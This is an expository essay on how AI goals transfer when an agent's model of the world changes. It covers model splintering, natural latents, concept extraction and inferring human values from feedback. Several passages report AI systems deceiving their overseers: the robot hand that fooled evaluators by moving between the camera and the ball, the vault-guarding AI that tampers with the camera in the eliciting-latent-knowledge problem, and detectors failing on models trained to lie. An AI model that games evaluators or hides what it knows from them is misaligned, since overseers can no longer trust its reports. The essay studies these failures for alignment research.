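People also learn that the things they value consist of parts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that, by default, people who learn that X consists of Y should value Y as they valued X. They would then still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter, instead of concluding that warmth does not exist and no longer caring about it.

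The article presents this as advice about what to value, not as a logical requirement. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent and would not want to change back. The article appeals to people who have not made up their minds, arguing that it would be odd to end up valuing nothing just because the universe does not match the way our brains first represented it.

The default is less helpful when the old concept covered several things. If people had valued both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as "warmth", they would learn that the two have little in common physically. They could go on valuing both, or decide that they had only ever cared about one.

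A goal can also rest on a false theory. Suppose people came to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. After learning that there is no such fluid, they could look for the most similar thing in the new physics, perhaps electricity. The article suggests it may be better to go back to the original feeling about warmth and connect that to the new model. To do this, an AI would need a record of where its goal came from as well as the goal itself. De Blanc's method keeps only the utilities of the old states, so it can't go back this way.

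An agent that keeps its old values as far as possible can still change its priorities. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian, but the egoist no longer has a single future self to care about, and may reasonably start to give some weight to people who are partly the same person as the egoist. The two may then agree more than they did before.

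The rule of rescue indicates which option to favor, but it provides no algorithm for locating the moving particles in a learned model or for deciding how much the chili pepper should count.

### Model splintering

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called a related problem "model splintering" and formally defined it in *model splintering formalism*. A model there consists of a set of features (such as temperature or colour), a set of possible environments, and probabilities that connect them. A second model refines the first if a map sends some or all of the second model's environments onto those of the first, and if its predictions for the old environments are at least as good as the first model's.

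A new reward function R* is a refactoring of the old one, R, if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that has an old counterpart. This is the same rule as de Blanc's, except that q is not random and may leave some new environments without a counterpart. Armstrong also asks for the refactoring to be natural, which roughly means simple. If there is exactly one natural refactoring, the goal carries over. Otherwise the reward function has splintered.

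Suppose a sorting machine earns 1 for each red object it collects. Every red object in its training data was a cube, and every blue one was egg-shaped. A refined model records both colour and shape. For any α between 0 and 1, the reward could be α for being red plus 1 − α for being a cube. All these rules agree on the training data, where a red cube earns 1 and a blue egg earns 0, but they disagree about a red egg, which earns α. Counting red objects and counting cubes are both simple rules, so the reward function splinters as soon as red eggs can occur.

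Only some new features cause a reward to splinter. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI learns its reward from a person who clicks on "happiness" or "disappointment". If the AI starts to record whether the person was already in a good mood, it can predict the clicks better, and their meaning stays the same. If it starts to record whether the person smiles, the reward may splinter, because the clicks and the smiles both seem to indicate happiness but can conflict.

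The order in which the model changes can hide an ambiguity in the goal. Suppose the sorting machine first moves to a wider environment while it still records only colour. Its reward extends naturally to all red objects. If it later adds shape to its model, "red" is still a feature, so the goal seems unambiguous even though the training data never showed whether it depended on colour or shape. The machine should therefore compare each new model with the data that originally defined the goal, not only with the previous model.

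Armstrong's definition is more useful for detecting ambiguity in a goal than for translating the goal into a new model. It identifies the cases that need a decision, which an average such as 0.503 does not. The machine can keep collecting red cubes, on which every rule agrees, and set the red eggs aside until someone says what to do with them. But the definition depends on what counts as natural, which Armstrong leaves open. If the standard is too loose, almost every refinement splinters the reward, because one can always invent an exception for a single object. The machine may settle on one rule and miss a real ambiguity if the standard is too strict.

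### When the transfer is exact

A goal usually depends on only part of the old model. Call that part z, so that the old utility is u(z). For the diamond maximizer, z is the number of carbon atoms that bond to four others. The goal transfers exactly if z is a function of the new state, which means that some rule g gives the value of z for every state n of the new model. The new utility is then u(g(n)), and for every action a

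Σ_n P(n|a) u(g(n)) = Σ_z P(z|a) u(z).

The left side is the expected utility the agent calculates in its new model. The right side is the expected utility of the original goal under the new model's probabilities for z. They are equal because the left side splits each term on the right into smaller terms that add up to it, so an agent that maximises one also maximises the other.

The new model doesn't have to preserve the rest of the old one. Temperature, for example, is a function of how particles move, so a heating controller that switches from a model of rooms to a model of molecules can keep its goal exactly. The condition is weaker than de Blanc's criterion, which matches every state and every movement as closely as possible. Here, φ can map a new state to several possible old states, as long as they all have the same utility. That is why dividing the middle place in two did no harm when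 the goal was the right end.

If the new model merges states with different utilities into one cell, no function on the cells can reproduce the agent's original utility.

Isotopes show that there can also be too many functions. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both identify carbon in every case the old model could describe. Either one transfers a goal exactly, but the resulting goals are different. Someone has to choose between them, because neither model determines which to use.

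Finding the function g can be difficult even when only one exists, because g has to be computed from the new model's states. Keeping the variables that matter to the goal fixed while the rest of the model changes avoids this search, provided that those variables keep their meaning as the model improves. The named properties from which Tamassia and colleagues calculate rewards could serve as these variables. However, if the new model distinguishes isotopes, someone would still have to decide which of them the property "carbon" covers.

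An exact transfer preserves the agent's goal, but not necessarily its plans. In the old corridor, an agent going from the left end to the right end planned three steps. In the new corridor it needs four, so its old plan would leave it one place short.

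## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

A goal transfers exactly if the variable it depends on is a function of the new model's states. De Blanc's method compares two finished models to match their states. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead how an agent could choose its concepts so that such a function must exist, even if the agent doesn't know what model another agent will use.

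They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations with the same probabilities. Each agent's model explains the observations with latent variables, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. Alice might explain the behaviour of a gas by its temperature, and Bob by the speeds of its molecules. Models with very different latents can make identical predictions, so agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee that Bob can express Alice's concepts in terms of his own.

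### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent Λ mediates between two parts, X₁ and X₂, if seeing one part doesn't help an agent that already knows Λ predict the other. A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it has both properties.

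Their main example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Take two chunks of the gas that are far apart. Either chunk is enough to work out the temperature very precisely, so temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates, because the motion of the molecules is chaotic, and the details of one chunk therefore say almost nothing about the other once the temperature is known. Other latents have only one of the two properties:

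| Latent | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature and the position of every molecule in the left chunk | Yes | No, because the right chunk doesn't determine the positions |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 °C | No, because either chunk still helps predict the other's exact temperature | Yes, except very close to 20 °C |

Some Markov chains also have natural latents. If a chain moves quickly among the states within each of two groups but rarely crosses between them, the group it occupies is approximately a natural latent between its current state and its state much later.

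### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then any redundant variable R must be a function of Λ.

For the exact case, fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) still always agree, since both equal R. For any value r,

P(R = r | Λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | Λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | Λ) = P(R = r | Λ)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so Λ settles whether R equals r.

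If the conditions hold only approximately, some uncertainty about R can remain, but it has a limit:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

Here H(R|Λ) is the entropy of R that remains once Λ is known. The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is the mutual information between the two parts given Λ. The other two terms are the redundancy errors.

For a given pair of observations, every mediator determines every redundant variable. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so no mediator contains less information than it does, and no redundant variable contains more. Two natural latents for the same pair therefore determine each other, which makes them the same apart from relabelling.

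### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂, and the agents agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. The converse assumes that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, separately, of X₂, which makes it redundant.

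Suppose Alice and Bob each have photographs of the front and back of a shipping container. Both photographs show whether it is red or blue, but only the front shows whether the seal on the door is intact. The colour is a natural latent, so Alice can count on Bob having it. If her latent is the colour and the seal together, it still mediates between the photographs, but Bob can use the colour alone and treat the seal as a random detail of the front photograph. He then predicts both photographs as well as Alice does without any concept that corresponds to the seal.

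The guarantee works in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's. Alice's latent also doesn't have to be natural, because any redundant variable is a function of Bob's latent, even one that doesn't mediate.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch, which shows whether the flips came up mostly heads or mostly tails.

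The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median unless the bias is close to one half. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

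The paper counts this error for both batches, so its bound on the uncertainty about the median given the bias is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch has no redundancy error, so the same proof gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. Someone who guessed the median from the bias alone would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

However, the median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of mutual information between the two batches. An agent that thinks in terms of the bias can almost always say what "mostly heads" refers to, but an agent that knows only "mostly heads" can't recover the bias.

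### What the agents have to agree on

The theorem is robust to small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always to small disagreements about predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, the agents consider a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

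The whole million-bit message is very nearly a natural latent for Alice. An empty latent is very nearly natural for Bob, because he sees almost nothing for it to explain. The error is about a billionth of a bit in each case. The agents' latents differ by a million bits, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits.

A partial fix is to require that a latent stay natural when an agent changes its mind about which view is right. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent stays approximately natural for a mixture of distributions however the weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Neither Alice's latent nor Bob's meets this requirement.

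A commenter on the tiny-mixtures post doubts that anything needs repair, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a subject. The commenter suggests counting two sets of predictions as close if they recommend similar policies. By that standard, Alice and Bob are far apart. If someone paid them to predict the channel's output from its input, Alice would copy the input and Bob would see no reason to.

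The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. Suppose two cameras each film a lamp on Monday and on Tuesday. The lamp's colour is random each day, and each camera's lens is either clean or scratched on both days. The natural latent depends on the division:

| Division of the recordings | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| One part per camera | The lamp's colour on each day |
| One part per day | The condition of each lens |

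If Alice divides the recordings by camera and Bob divides them by day, they can find natural latents that have no information in common, so neither latent determines the other.

### Exact natural latents are rare

An exact natural latent exists only if some variable can be determined with certainty from either observation alone and explains everything the observations have in common. A little noise is enough to rule this out. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers two readings of the same fair coin toss. If they always match, the toss is an exact natural latent. If a fresh toss replaces the second reading 1% of the time, every pair of readings is possible, so any variable that each reading alone determines with certainty must be constant. A constant can't explain the mutual information between the readings, which has fallen only from 1 bit to 0.955, so there is no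 exact natural latent.

The post relates natural latents to two older measures of what variables have in common. Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that both observations determine, and Wyner measured the simplest mediator. If the second reading is wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Largest variable that both readings determine | 0 |
| Mutual information between the readings | 0.531 |
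| Simplest mediator | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal.

Approximate natural latents have a minimum error too. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates it for two measurements with a joint normal distribution. The redundancy error is how much the second measurement reveals about the latent once the first is known. When the measurements are almost identical, even the best exact mediator, which explains all of their mutual information, has a redundancy error of about half a bit. An agent can reduce this by leaving some of the mutual information unexplained, but that counts as a second kind of error, and the larger of the two is still at least about 0.21 bits.

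In the coin example, the half bit comes from estimating the bias. However long the first batch of flips is, a second batch of equal length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The missing information concerns the last digits of the bias, so it would affect only decisions that depend on them.

A natural latent can also be random, in which case it is not a function of the observations. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gives a computer-checked proof that if a random latent is approximately natural for two observations with finitely many values, then some function of those observations is also approximately natural. An earlier proof had a flaw. The function's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the random latent, and a later proof reduced this factor to 96. If the random latent has a total error of 0.001 bits,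 the bound for the function is 0.096 bits. At 0.1 bits, the bound is 9.6 bits, which is too loose to be useful for most concepts.

### When two learned sets of concepts are equivalent

The translation problem arises in practice when researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a neural network. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can find very different concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, study when this can happen.

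They describe a set of concepts by the probabilities Q of the concepts and a channel K, which gives the probability of each pattern of network activity given each concept. In their small example, the activity is either low or high:

| | Probability of the concept | Chance of low activity | Chance of high activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, concept a | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First model, concept b | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
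| Second model, concept c | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second model, concept d | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

(The main text of the paper prints the first model's channel with two entries swapped, but the appendix has it right.)

Both models predict that activity will be low half the time, so no amount of data on the activity could distinguish them. But if activity is high, the first model assigns probability 1/2 to each of a and b, while the second assigns probability 1 to d.

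A model with Q and K is "Blackwell coarser" than a model with Q′ and K′ if some stochastic matrix T satisfies

Q′ = TQ and K = K′T.

In the example, T turns a into c with probability 2/3 and into d with probability 1/3, and always turns b into d. So the first model is coarser than the second. Whenever this relation holds, the two models predict the same activity, because KQ = K′TQ = K′Q′.

T changes the concept before the concept produces any activity, so K is a pre-garbling of K′, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the channels. The theorem does apply if we treat the concept as a signal about the activity. Someone who knows the second model's concept can use Bayes' rule to reverse T and draw a concept for the first model without looking at the activity. The first model's concept is therefore a garbling of the second's, and can't be more useful for any decision about the activity. For example,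 someone guessing whether the activity is low or high is always right if they know the second model's concept, but only 3/4 of the time if they know the first's.

Squires and Ravikumar call two models equivalent if each is coarser than the other. By the same argument, equivalent sets of concepts are equally useful for every decision about the activity.

Two models can also predict the same activity when neither is a coarser version of the other. Suppose a third model has two equally likely concepts, "low" and "high", each of which produces the matching activity 90% of the time. It also predicts low activity half the time, but no T translates its concepts into the first model's, or the first model's into its own.

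Squires and Ravikumar prove that identical predictions imply equivalence if the channels meet two conditions. Every model must give each concept its own input to one shared noise process, and different distributions of inputs to that process must always produce different distributions of outputs. Adding normally distributed noise of a fixed size meets the second condition, as does adding no noise.

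A stronger result holds for a version of sparse autoencoders. It assumes that each concept has a direction and that the activity is a weighted sum of the active concepts' directions. If at most s concepts are active at once and any 2s directions are linearly independent, the activity determines the concepts up to their names and scales. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on directions, so they don't have this guarantee. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model of exactly the right form.

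### A perfect translation that loses the decision

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers shared information but not utility, so a concept can translate perfectly and still omit what a decision depends on. Suppose the shipping container holds food, and an aid worker has to decide whether to hand it out. The seal is intact with probability 0.8, whatever the container's colour. Handing out the food has utility 1 if the seal is intact and −10 if it is broken, because the food may then be contaminated. Keeping the food has utility 0.

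An aid worker who sees the front photograph hands out the food only if the seal is intact, and gets 0.8 on average. An aid worker who knows only the natural latent, the colour, would average −1.2 by handing it out (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10). This worker therefore withholds it and gets 0. The decision loss is 0.8, even though the colour is an exact natural latent and any two agents can translate it.

One remedy is to choose observations that both contain the detail. If both are photographs of the front, taken a few minutes apart, either one shows whether the seal is intact, so that detail is redundant too. Every mediator, including Bob's, must then determine it.

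If a goal depends only on a redundant variable R, the theorem does protect decisions. In the exact case, R is a function g of Bob's latent, which is the condition for transferring the goal exactly. In the approximate case, Bob can guess the most likely value of R. By a standard inequality, his guess is wrong with probability at most half of H(R|Λ), measured in bits. If he acts on the guess, then

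decision loss ≤ ½ H(R|Λ) × (highest utility − lowest utility).

In the coin example, Bob would lose at most 2.9% of the range of utilities when betting on the median if he knew only the bias. But this guarantee requires two observations that each reveal what the goal is about, and the diamond maximizer might not have two such observations for carbon atoms buried inside a rock.

### Do AI systems' concepts converge?

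Wentworth and Lorell expect many different minds to use natural latents, because a system with limited capacity has a reason to keep the smallest mediator. They cite evidence that neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to.

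The main objection is that today's models agree because they learn from the same kind of data. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* points out that people took the photographs and wrote the text in that data, and chose subjects that matter at a human scale. A model trained only on quantum simulations might develop concepts with no counterpart in ours. On this view, even temperature depends on how an observer chooses to coarse-grain a gas.

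Some of the similarity may also come from how researchers build and compare the models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, which suggests that shared architecture accounts for much of the agreement. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), architecture type predicted similarity better than training data source did, but only on one of two measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances, not just on how items relate to each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

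The best reply to the objection about human-scale data comes from models of things nobody sees in daily life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in their inputs, architectures and training tasks. Their representations were significantly similar, and became more so as the models' performance improved, which photographs and everyday text can't explain. But human theories and instruments still shaped the data, and similarity between the models' representations doesn't show that the models share our concepts.

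Shared data and the theory of natural latents can also be complementary explanations, because the translation theorem assumes that both agents predict the same observations. Training an AI on human data makes that assumption easier to meet, and the theorem can then explain why some of the AI's concepts translate into ours. The theorem doesn't guarantee translation if the AI learns mainly from instruments that measure things people never observe.

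Overall similarity between two models does not show that a particular concept translates from one to the other. Two models could represent almost everything about shipping containers in the same way while only one records whether the seal is intact. To check whether a goal about the seal would carry over, a researcher would have to test whether the other model's latent variables determine whether the seal is intact.

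## Inferring values from people who describe the world in coarser terms

An AI often has to learn its goal from people whose picture of its behaviour is less detailed than its own. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the better one, and the AI looked for a reward function that explained their choices. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators approved because it looked as if it was grasping the ball. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

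Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose changing how the AI interprets feedback instead of what evaluators see. If the AI knows that the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball, it can conclude that they want the hand to hold the ball, not to be in front of it.

### Feedback on what a person believes happened

Call a full course of events a trajectory, ξ. In Lang and Forré's model, a person describes trajectories with a set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The person's ontology gives each trajectory a strength λ_i(ξ) for every feature i, and the person likes or dislikes each feature by some weight R_i. The value of a trajectory is the weighted sum

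G(ξ) = Σ_i λ_i(ξ) R_i.

This ontology can be very coarse without losing anything the person values, because trajectories with the same feature strengths have the same value. The trouble is that the person may be wrong about the features. After an observation o, such as a clip, the person believes that each feature is present with strength ε_i(o), and gives the feedback

F(o) = Σ_i ε_i(o) R_i.

The weights are the same in both formulas, so the AI tries to work them out from the feedback and then uses them to value what really happens. For now, we assume that the AI knows the person's features and beliefs, and that the feedback is an exact number.

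Suppose the person cares about two features. A grasp has a weight of 3 and each crack in the ball has a weight of −5, but the AI doesn't know this. It shows the person two clips:

| Clip | True grasps and cracks | Grasps and cracks the person believes in | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| Hand grasps the ball and cracks its far side | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 |

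Both clips give the same equation, 1 × R_grasp + 0 × R_crack = 3. The AI correctly learns that a grasp is worth 3, even from the clip that doesn't contain one. But the feedback is consistent with any weight for cracks.

This matters if the AI must choose between two grips. A firm grip always holds the ball but cracks its far side, so it is worth 3 − 5 = −2. A gentle grip holds the ball 80% of the time and never cracks it, so it is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. An AI that assumes cracks have a weight of 0 picks the firm grip, so its decision loss is 2.4 − (−2) = 4.4.

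One more clip determines the weight R_crack. The hand grasps the ball and cracks the near side, and the person sees the crack and gives feedback of −2. That means 3 + R_crack = −2, so R_crack = −5. The AI now knows that the firm grip is bad, although the person still can't see the cracks it makes.

In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, so the feedback is compatible with a reward function that favors security flaws. Adding another piece of code in which the evaluator does notice such a flaw removes the ambiguity.

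### When feedback determines the values

Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete if the feedback on all the observations fixes the value of every trajectory. In other words, any change in the weights that leaves all the feedback the same must also leave all the values the same. They prove that this holds if the true features of every trajectory are a combination of the features that the person believes in after various observations:

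λ(ξ) = Σ_o Z(ξ,o) ε(o) for every trajectory ξ.

The coefficients Z can be any numbers, including negative ones. Multiplying both sides by the weights gives

G(ξ) = Σ_o Z(ξ,o) F(o),

so the AI can calculate the value of any trajectory from the feedback alone. If the weights could be anything, the condition is also necessary.

For example, a hand that cracks the ball without grasping it has the features (0, 1). These are the features the person believed the near-side clip had minus those they believed the first clip had, (1, 1) − (1, 0). The event's value is therefore −2 − 3 = −5, even though no clip showed it. With only the first two clips, every combination has zero cracks, so the condition fails.

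People can thus be wrong about many observations, as long as they sometimes notice each thing they care about and notice these things in different combinations. If every visible crack came with a loud bang that the person also disliked, the feedback would determine only the sum of the two weights.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The AI can infer her weights for these features (−2, 2, 1 and −1) from four ratings, or from three if it starts with the information that the weights for scariness and moral lessons are negatives of each other.

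Small errors in the feedback can grow in the calculation. The AI finds Alice's weight for rule-breaking by adding two ratings and subtracting three times another rating. If each rating can be off by up to 0.1, the weight can be off by as much as 0.5. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of the theory to future work.

### Using the AI's features in place of the person's

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when an AI can use its own features instead. λ̂(ξ) is the AI's description of a trajectory ξ, and ε̂(o) is its account, in its own terms, of what the person believes after an observation o. The AI's model covers the person's model if, for any weights the person might put on their features, some weights on the AI's features give the same values and the same feedback.

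If the AI's model covers the person's and is complete, any weights on the AI's features that reproduce the feedback also give every trajectory its correct value. The AI therefore doesn't have to identify the person's features. (The printed theorem has the symbol for feedback where the symbol for value should be, but the proof is right.)

A linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ that recovers the person's features from the AI's. Lang and Forré prove that the AI's model covers the person's if such a map also agrees with the person's beliefs:

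Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory, and Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o) for every observation.

Suppose the AI counts cracks on the near and far sides separately. Ψ then leaves grasps unchanged and adds the two crack counts. The person's weights of 3 for grasps and −5 for cracks become 3, −5 and −5 on the AI's features. De Blanc's method had to find a map between two models before it could transfer a goal. Here Ψ must exist, but the AI doesn't have to find it, because it fits its weights directly to the feedback.

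To write the second equation, the AI must account for what the person fails to notice. Suppose the AI detects the far-side crack in the second clip from a slight movement of the ball, and assumes the person noticed it too. It then reads the feedback as R_grasp + R_far = 3. Since it knows from the first clip that a grasp is worth 3, it concludes that far-side cracks don't matter and picks the firm grip.

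Richer features also give the AI more to learn. The three clips determine both of the person's weights, but none of them shows a far-side crack that the person noticed, so the AI's weight for far-side cracks is still unknown. Either a clip from behind or knowing that the person dislikes cracks equally on both sides would determine that weight.

Lang and Forré use this kind of knowledge in an example with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. There are 16 arrangements, but only three if rotations and reflections don't matter. The AI distinguishes all 16 and knows that only pressing the button can earn a reward. If it also assumes that rotating or reflecting an arrangement doesn't change the reward, the evaluator's feedback determines the values. Without that assumption, the AI could infer a reward for pressing in one arrangement and a penalty for pressing in its mirror image. The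 feedback could not correct this mistake, because the two arrangements look the same from the evaluator's position.

### Why the translation has to be linear

The value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of the person's features. If each of those features is a weighted sum of the AI's features, then the value is too, and the AI can learn it by fitting one weight for each of its own features.

This can fail if the translation isn't linear. Suppose the AI records only whether each of two fingers touches the ball, and the person counts it as a grasp when both do. Touching with either finger alone is worth 0, so each finger needs a weight of 0, which makes touching with both worth 0 instead of 3. If the AI has feedback only on clips with no contact or with both fingers, it might give each finger a weight of 1.5 and reward a hand that touches the ball with only one. A more flexible formula could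 represent the grasp, but Lang and Forré's theorems don't cover it.

They suggest applying the theory to large neural networks, whose internal activations would serve as the AI's features:

1. Show the network the same observations as the person, in a way that gives it the person's blind spots.
2. Train a linear probe, which assigns a weight to each number in the activations, to predict the person's feedback.
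3. Apply the same probe to the activations of the unrestricted network while it reads full trajectories, and use the result as the reward.

The first step is the most speculative. It needs no special measures if the information is missing from the observations and greater ability can't help recover it. Otherwise, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They do not test the proposal.

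### Evidence from inside neural networks

Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that a linear translation could exist, because these map a network's activations to features that people can interpret. The similarity is not exact, however. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula for the features as

z = f(Wx + b),

where x is the activations and f is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. With that choice of f, f(left + right − 1) is 1 if both fingers touch the ball and 0 otherwise. A sparse autoencoder could therefore find the grasp even though no linear map can.

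Sparse autoencoders may also find the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of them, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. They mainly recovered the most common features, so they may miss the ones needed to represent goals that depend on rare harms.

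On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones (for example, 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

A linear translation may still exist, which is all the theorems require. Linear probes, which look for one chosen concept, are a more direct test. The same review of benchmarks cites work in which ordinary linear classifiers beat probes built on sparse autoencoders. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes for whether a statement is true generalise reasonably well after limited training.

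*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained such probes on plain text and applied them to chat-formatted text. The probes ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another. But the activations also distinguished claims that people of a past era believed from claims they rejected, along a direction almost unrelated to truth. This could be a problem for prompting a network to think like an evaluator, because the prompt may change only a separate record of what people believe. A probe for the facts would then still detect the crack that the evaluator missed.

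### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI that answers questions in human terms can fail in a similar way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. If the AI's plan involves tampering with the camera, its model must represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but people who see only the picture will think the diamond is safe. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the AI's model. For instance, if the model records what is at every position in space, the reporter should use that to work out whether the diamond is in the vault.

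Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after seeing the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so both fit correct training data equally well. If people make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better. Lang and Forré's proposal requires both simulating the person's beliefs to interpret feedback and translating the AI's own model to value what really happened.

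The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, received 197 proposals in a prize contest, but the problem still has no general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on training with an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator unless something other than performance favours honesty.

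The proofs assume that the person and the AI use the same variables, so they leave out the difficulty of translating between ontologies. They also do not rule out methods that examine the AI's activations, or rewards based on inferred values instead of the evaluator's direct judgement.

Some methods use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 80% accuracy on a task where people scored 60%. But its method failed when the "better" poems were those that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model linked mentioning the sun to quality. Such methods can bring out what a model already knows, but learning a particular person's values still requires information from that person.

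Unsupervised elicitation methods can also pick out the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of them, along with methods that train on easy questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones. On political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. No method was reliable when another feature stood out more than truth, and combining methods only partly helped.

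Lie detectors have a related weakness. In *Did you lie?* (2026), detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.65 on models trained to lie.

Newer tools describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, including about a secret word that the other model hints at but never states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and a second to reconstruct it from the description alone, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. But the tests on artificial activations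 showed that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong features, so a high reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is accurate.

Such a tool's stated confidence may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that, inside the oracles it tested, the direction for stated confidence is almost unrelated to the direction for correctness.
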